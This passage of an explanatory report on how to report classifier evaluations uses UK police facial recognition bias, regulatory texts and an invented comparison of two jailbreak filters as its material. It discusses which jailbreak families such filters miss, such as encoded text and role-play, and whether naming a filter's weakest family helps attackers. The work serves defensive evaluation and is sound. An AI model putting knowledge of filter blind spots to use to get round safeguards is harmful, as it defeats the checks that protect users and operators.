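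The pooled rate depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for searches with the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of searches with a false candidate fell from 34% to 13%, mainly because most people arrested are white men. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but the disparity between groups is large. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests and 9% of the false top candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates.

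The people at risk are innocent people with a custody photograph on file, rather than those in the images that police submit, because a search may turn someone on file into a suspect.

### The decision to lower the threshold again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. The council ordered a higher threshold, which, according to its documents, significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change.

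Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later official inspection, reports that the council both announced the higher threshold and lowered it again in November 2024.

The test results suggest that very few of the lost matches were real. If the higher threshold was at most 0.90 and the operational images were as good as the test images, no more than about 15% of searches could have concerned people in the database, since only 14% returned a match at that threshold. Raising the threshold removed about 8% of true identifications in the test, so real matches would account for only about 1 point of the 42-point drop. With poor camera images, true matches would score lower and a strict threshold would remove many more of them. According to Biometric Update,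 the inspection found that successful matches did fall. To settle the question, the council would have needed the outcomes of searches at both thresholds, because the share of searches that returned a match includes both true and false candidates.

The Home Office and the council declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office's summary gives a detection rate of over 99% at the operational setting. If that figure comes from the published test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, because detection was only 97.4% at 0.85. At 0.80, the false identification rate was already 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The summary mentions only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

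### Responses and what has happened since

The Home Office's main defence is that no decision rests on the algorithm alone. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each possible match, and police must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office also reported that it had bought a replacement algorithm and asked for an inspection, and that police had reissued their guidance.

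The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. It knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this to luck, DIGIT reported. Liberty, a civil rights group, asked how many people the system had wrongly identified. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology was useful only to those who accept its biases.

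The inspection report, published in November 2026, weakens the argument from human review. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes its finding that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence. Inspectors found a small number of cases where officers relied too heavily on the technology, but could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. In the press release *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate (HMICFRS) acknowledges steps to deal with bias but asks for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, objects that police are still searching at biased settings.

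In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, to be in operation in 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* now gives 2027. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested this algorithm. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the algorithm found everyone it should have and made no false identifications in any group, over a wide range of thresholds. With results like these, an operator no longer has to give up detections to reduce bias. But a test in which an algorithm makes no errors cannot show how it fails, and the differences between groups might return with harder images.

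### What carries over to language models

Evaluators of language models can adopt most of this reporting directly. A developer of a jailbreak filter could publish false alarms and misses at five thresholds for each language, as the National Physical Laboratory did for each ethnic group. Readers could then choose their own threshold and check a claim such as "over 99%" against the table. The developer would also need to disclose the threshold in use, which the British authorities have not done.

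Chatbot safety evaluations can't easily get labels as reliable as those in face recognition. Records usually establish whether two photographs show the same person. The one difficult case in the British test was a pair of identical twins, and the researchers left comparisons between them out of the analysis. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and the judge models in the previous section gave conflicting labels to many answers. A miss rate reported to one decimal place is less meaningful when the labels are this uncertain.

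Language-model evaluators also have far less data. NIST can measure very low false match rates because governments hold millions of photographs of identified people, while one of the jailbreak families discussed earlier had 19 prompts. Even the British test, with thousands of searches, included too few people to measure small differences between groups.

The third advantage is that the groups are agreed. The British test used police ethnicity codes and covered the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. Nobody has a comparable list of jailbreak families, and attackers can invent a new family after the evaluation. Results for known families can show where a filter is weak, but they cannot put an upper limit on its miss rate for a new family.

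## What evaluation reports should contain

Existing rules on AI evaluation rarely require a table like the one the National Physical Laboratory published for the British police database. Some require accuracy figures, and others require confidence intervals. The medical standards come closest to requiring everything a reader needs to compare two tools.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, border control or police work, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They must declare that level, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also describe the accuracy a buyer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Providers need to describe performance for specific groups of people only "when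 appropriate".

The duty is stronger for the technical documentation that providers must also keep for the authorities. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes accuracy both overall and for specific groups, the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports. A regulator may therefore see accuracy figures by group that the buyer doesn't get.

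None of these provisions mentions a decision threshold, an FPR or a confidence interval. A provider might declare an AUC as its accuracy metric, but this would be hard to defend for a system that runs at a fixed threshold, because Annex IV requires providers to explain why their metrics are appropriate for the system. *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also urges them to communicate performance "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", although a recital only guides how courts and regulators read the law. An AUC of 0.906 could well be misleading for a tool that misses most attacks at its working threshold.

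These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier, partly because technical standards were late. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

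Even then, the provisions will leave out much of what earlier sections covered. They refer only to groups of people, so a provider would not have to report results by attack family. A jailbreak filter on a general chat service would probably not count as high-risk.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Under Article 113, the chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties in the Act bind them whether or not they sign it.

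Signatories to the code whose models could pose systemic risks send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes the risks, evaluations and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others who repeat the work get the same result).

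The AI Office can cite external validity as a reason to ask whether a filter's threshold still works on real traffic. But the code does not prescribe a false positive rate, an interval or a table of attack families for a safeguard. The risk tiers it requires developers to define concern how dangerous the model is, not the score at which a filter raises an alarm.

### Guidance on benchmark evaluations

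In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. It also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each test item alongside the aggregate. Item-level results are useful here because readers can sort them into new subgroups.

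Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should go further and ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes, the distribution of severity, and how much the result on each task varies when the agent repeats it. The researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, point out that an accuracy score counts an answer in the wrong format and the deletion of a company's database as one failure each.

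In a document published in July 2026, the International Network tells third-party evaluators to state the purpose of an evaluation before they run it and to measure the parts of a skill separately. The document excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help to someone reporting on a jailbreak filter. NIST also released draft templates for public AI documentation in July and accepted comments until 16 September. A later version could include fields for thresholds and subgroups.

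STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain which results would indicate a dangerous capability and which would rule it out, and to give confidence intervals and the number of runs. These thresholds apply to the model's test score, so a report could follow STREAM closely and still leave out how many harmless chemistry questions the developer's filter blocks.

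### Medical reporting standards

Medical researchers have long had to report on tests with a cut-off, and their reporting standards are more specific. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It calls for researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and to explain how they chose any threshold used to turn a probability into a classification.

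STARD-AI (2025) extends STARD 2015, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under STARD 2015, authors define and explain the cut-off for a positive result and state whether they chose it before or after seeing the data. They also report the counts of correct and incorrect results, with intervals for the accuracy estimates. STARD-AI adds items on algorithmic bias and fairness. Many medical journals ask authors to follow such checklists, though neither standard is a law.

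| Text | Decision threshold | Interval | Results by subgroup | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For groups of people, mainly in documents for the authorities | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Not prescribed for safeguards | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Only on developers who sign |
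| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Not required | Recommended | Item-level results suggested | No |
| International Network | Not required | Not required | Advises measuring parts of a skill separately | No |
| STREAM | For the model's test score | Yes | Not required | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, if the model classifies | Yes | Yes, for key subgroups | Through journals |
| STARD-AI | Yes | Yes | Analyses of variation and bias | Through journals |

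A developer of a jailbreak filter could adopt the two medical standards with few changes. The subgroups in those standards are mostly groups of patients, so the developer would need to add attack families and languages as subgroups.

### Safeguard claims in system cards

AI companies publish many of their safeguard results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its filter blocked 496 of 500 requests for help with biological weapons. That is a true positive rate (TPR) of 99.2%, but a filter that blocked every question about biology would have a higher TPR.

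A reader therefore needs the false positive rate of the same filter at the same threshold, measured both on ordinary traffic and on harmless biology questions. The share of harmless questions that the chat model refuses without its filter cannot replace these rates, because it describes a different system. If the company chose the threshold after seeing the 500 test requests, the 99.2% figure is probably too high as well.

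The four misses could also all be in the same language. If the test included 20 requests in that language, the filter blocked only 80% of them, compared with 100% of the requests in other languages. A reader could see this in a table of counts by language, but not in the total.

### A reporting form

The following form applies these points to the invented detectors A and B, whose ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 6.6%. Suppose an evaluator sets thresholds on calibration data, then tests both detectors on a separate set of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign requests. Each threshold keeps the FPR within its budget with 95% confidence, so at the 1% budget only 38 of the 5,000 calibration scores may exceed the threshold. This lowers A's TPR to 48%, from 60% at an FPR of exactly 1%.

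| Field | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Screening requests to a chat service; a person reviews each alarm | Same |
| False-positive budget | 1%; results at 5% and 10% for other operators | Same |
| Unit counted | One request, with at most one from each user | Same |
| Labels | Two people labelled each request and a third settled disagreements | Same |
| Calibration data | 5,000 benign requests from the service, separate from training and test data | Same |
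| Realised FPR at 1% budget, with 95% interval | 0.8% (0.6% to 1.0%) | 0.8% (0.6% to 1.0%) |
| TPR at 1% budget | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| TPR at 5% budget (realised FPR 4.5%) | 62.4% | 47.2% |
| TPR at 10% budget (realised FPR 9.4%) | 65.8% | 85.3% |
| ROC curve | Full curve, plus the part below 5% FPR on a logarithmic axis | Same |
| Worst subgroup for detection, of those with at least 100 cases | Encoded text, 4 of 100 caught | Role-play, 40 of 380 caught |
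| Worst subgroup for false alarms | Swahili, 20 of 500 flagged | No difference between languages |
| Costs assumed | 1 request in 1,000 is harmful; a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | Same |
| Net benefit per million requests | +400 | +80 |
| AUC, as a supplement | 0.836 | 0.906 |

The results by subgroup need their own table, with the number of cases in each row. These are the results at the 1% budget:

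| Subgroup | Cases | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: direct requests | 500 | 300 (60%) | 60 (12%) |
| Harmful: role-play | 380 | 175 (46%) | 40 (11%) |
| Harmful: encoded text | 100 | 4 (4%) | 59 (59%) |
| Harmful: poems | 20 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Benign: English | 8,000 | 48 (0.6%) | 64 (0.8%) |
| Benign: Spanish | 1,500 | 12 (0.8%) | 12 (0.8%) |
| Benign: Swahili | 500 | 20 (4.0%) | 4 (0.8%) |

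Compared with B, A catches three times as many harmful requests, but it catches hardly any that contain encoded text. A also meets the 1% limit on the false positive rate (FPR) only on average, since a harmless request in Swahili is nearly seven times as likely to set off an alarm as one in English. The operator would not learn this from the realised FPR of 0.8%.

The intended use comes first in the form because it determines the budget and the unit. For an agent monitor, the unit would be a whole task, and the evaluator would also state how many times the agent attempted each task. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times.

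The entry for labels matters most when a language model grades the answers. The International Network recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and the report should give the sample's size and the rate of agreement.

The evaluator should state the cost ratio and the assumed base rate, so that a reader with different figures can recalculate the net benefit. The ROC curve similarly lets an operator who can accept a false positive rate of 3% read off the TPR at that rate without asking the developer for another test. With 10,000 benign requests, however, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.01%, so the curve contains no information about rates below that.

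The AUC comes last, but it can still help researchers compare A and B with earlier detectors for which only the AUC is available.

### When a ranking needs no qualification

An evaluator can say without qualification that one tool is better than another if the first dominates the second across the plausible range of thresholds and in every subgroup with enough data. This means that, at every false-positive budget in the range, the first tool catches at least as many harmful cases overall and in each harmful subgroup, and raises no more false alarms in each benign subgroup. The evaluator should write down the range of budgets and the list of subgroups before seeing the results.

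Evaluators should run both tools at the thresholds that operators would use for everybody. Detector C, from the section on toxicity classifiers, would pass a comparison of the groups' ROC curves but fail at a shared threshold.

Even a tool that is better in every subgroup will sometimes score slightly worse in one by chance. The evaluator can allow for this by setting a tolerance, such as 5 or 10 percentage points, and checking whether a paired confidence interval rules out a larger loss. The confidence interval for the tool's overall lead should also exclude zero at each budget.

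The tolerance gives a meaning to "enough data". Suppose two detectors are equally good in a subgroup but give different verdicts on a share d of its harmful cases. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss larger than the tolerance, at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

number of harmful cases = 6.2 × d / tolerance²

If the detectors disagree on 20% of cases, a subgroup needs about 124 cases for a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 495 for a tolerance of 5. If a subgroup is too small for the chosen tolerance, the report should list it as untested and exclude it from the claim.

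The evaluator doesn't have to correct this test for the number of subgroups, because extra subgroups make it harder to pass. If the tool that seems better is in fact much worse in one subgroup, the evaluator would give an unqualified ranking only if the check for that subgroup went wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other subgroups there are.

A ranking that passes still applies only to cases like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. It explains that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on similar questions in general. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about similar questions in general should use the interval for that accuracy, which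 is wider.

A and B fail the test even for an operator who will never accept an FPR above 1%. A has the higher TPR overall at every budget up to that level, but B is far better on encoded text and raises fewer false alarms in Swahili. A correct summary would be:

> With a false-positive budget of 1%, A caught 48% of harmful requests and B caught 16%. Of 100 requests that contained encoded text, B caught 59 and A caught 4. A flagged 4% of harmless requests in Swahili and B flagged 0.8%. With a budget of 10%, B caught more harmful requests overall. The test contained too few poems for a comparison.

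The evaluator could also narrow the claim, for example by saying only that A catches more direct requests and role-play attacks at a 1% budget. In either case, the exceptions belong next to the ranking, because many readers will miss them if they appear only in an appendix.

### Small subgroups and chance findings

Reports should include small subgroups even though their rates are noisy, and should give the count and confidence interval for each. For example, detector A caught 1 of 20 poems, which is compatible with a true TPR from about 0.1% to 25%. Readers who see only "5%" will take it too seriously, but if the report leaves poems out, they may assume that the detector works on them.

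Statistical models can make such estimates more stable by borrowing information from other cases. Keller and colleagues use regression models that estimate the difficulty of individual test items, and Longjohn (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, addresses the uncertainty in scores that combine several tasks. A simple way to borrow information is to add imaginary cases to a small subgroup at the detector's average rate. With 20 such cases at A's average of 48%, the estimate for poems becomes

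(1 + 20 × 0.48) / (20 + 20) = 26.5%

The adjusted figure is a better estimate if poems resemble other attacks. But if A really cannot recognise poems, the adjustment hides that weakness, so reports should give the raw count beside any adjusted figure.

Splitting results into many subgroups can produce findings by chance. Comparing two equally good detectors in 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. An evaluator who reports a reversal in one subgroup should therefore correct for the number of comparisons, or describe the finding as exploratory and test it again on new data.

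The subgroup with the worst score is especially likely to look worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches exactly half of the attacks in each of ten families, and the evaluator has 50 prompts per family. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 39% on average, just by chance. A second test of that family would show how much of the gap is real. Until then, the operator can treat the low rate as a warning, which makes it more useful than a mean that hides the gap.

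### Choosing the subgroups

An author can hide a weakness by grouping cases differently. If the evaluator of A and B had combined role-play and encoded text into "disguised requests", A would have caught 179 of 480 (37%) and B 99 of 480 (21%). A would then seem better on disguised requests, and the table would not show its failure on encoded text. An author who wanted to make A look bad could instead divide encoded text into five kinds and list A's failures on each.

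Committing to a list of subgroups beforehand prevents evaluators from choosing subgroups to suit the results, but they could still choose a convenient list. It is safer to take the list from a source they don't control, such as the families in a public benchmark, the languages with the most users on the service, or past incidents. Publishing item-level results is the best protection, because critics can then regroup the cases themselves. This is a good reason to strengthen the suggestion in NIST's draft, at least for evaluations that a developer uses to justify a release.

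### Publishing thresholds and weaknesses

Detailed results could help attackers, but some details are more dangerous than others. Reporting that a filter has a TPR of 48% at a 1% budget does not reveal its scores or how to lower them. Publishing the raw score that triggers an alarm would be riskier if attackers could also see their own prompts' scores, and buyers rarely need it. The form therefore has fields for the budget and the realised rates.

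The name of the weakest attack family is more sensitive, because someone who learns that A misses 96% of encoded requests no longer has to search for a method. Keeping the name secret offers limited protection, since an attacker with access to the service could find the weakness by trying a few published methods, but it may give the developer time to fix the problem. One compromise is to publish the number of families and the lowest TPR immediately, give the full table to regulators and customers under confidentiality, and publish the family's name once the problem is fixed. The EU code already provides a confidential channel, since model reports go to the AI Office.

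Withholding the test questions is easier to justify. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that developers train on them. According to FedScoop, Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. An evaluator can keep the questions private and still publish counts, intervals and rates.

### Buyers who want one number

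Many buyers compare dozens of products and don't have time to read two tables for each. They can use a single number, but it should be measured under the conditions in which they will use the tool. An operator with a false-positive budget can compare true-positive rates at that budget, and one with a cost ratio can compare net benefit. A supplier could provide a calculator that takes either value and returns a single figure, with a warning about any subgroup in which the products' ranking reverses.

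The right figure depends on the buyer's purpose. In the International Network's example of a hiring tool, one employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another to screen out unqualified ones. The Princeton researchers say 90% accuracy may be enough for an AI agent when a person checks its work, but not when the agent acts alone. A single published ranking cannot suit all these buyers unless the leading tool passes the test for an unqualified ranking.
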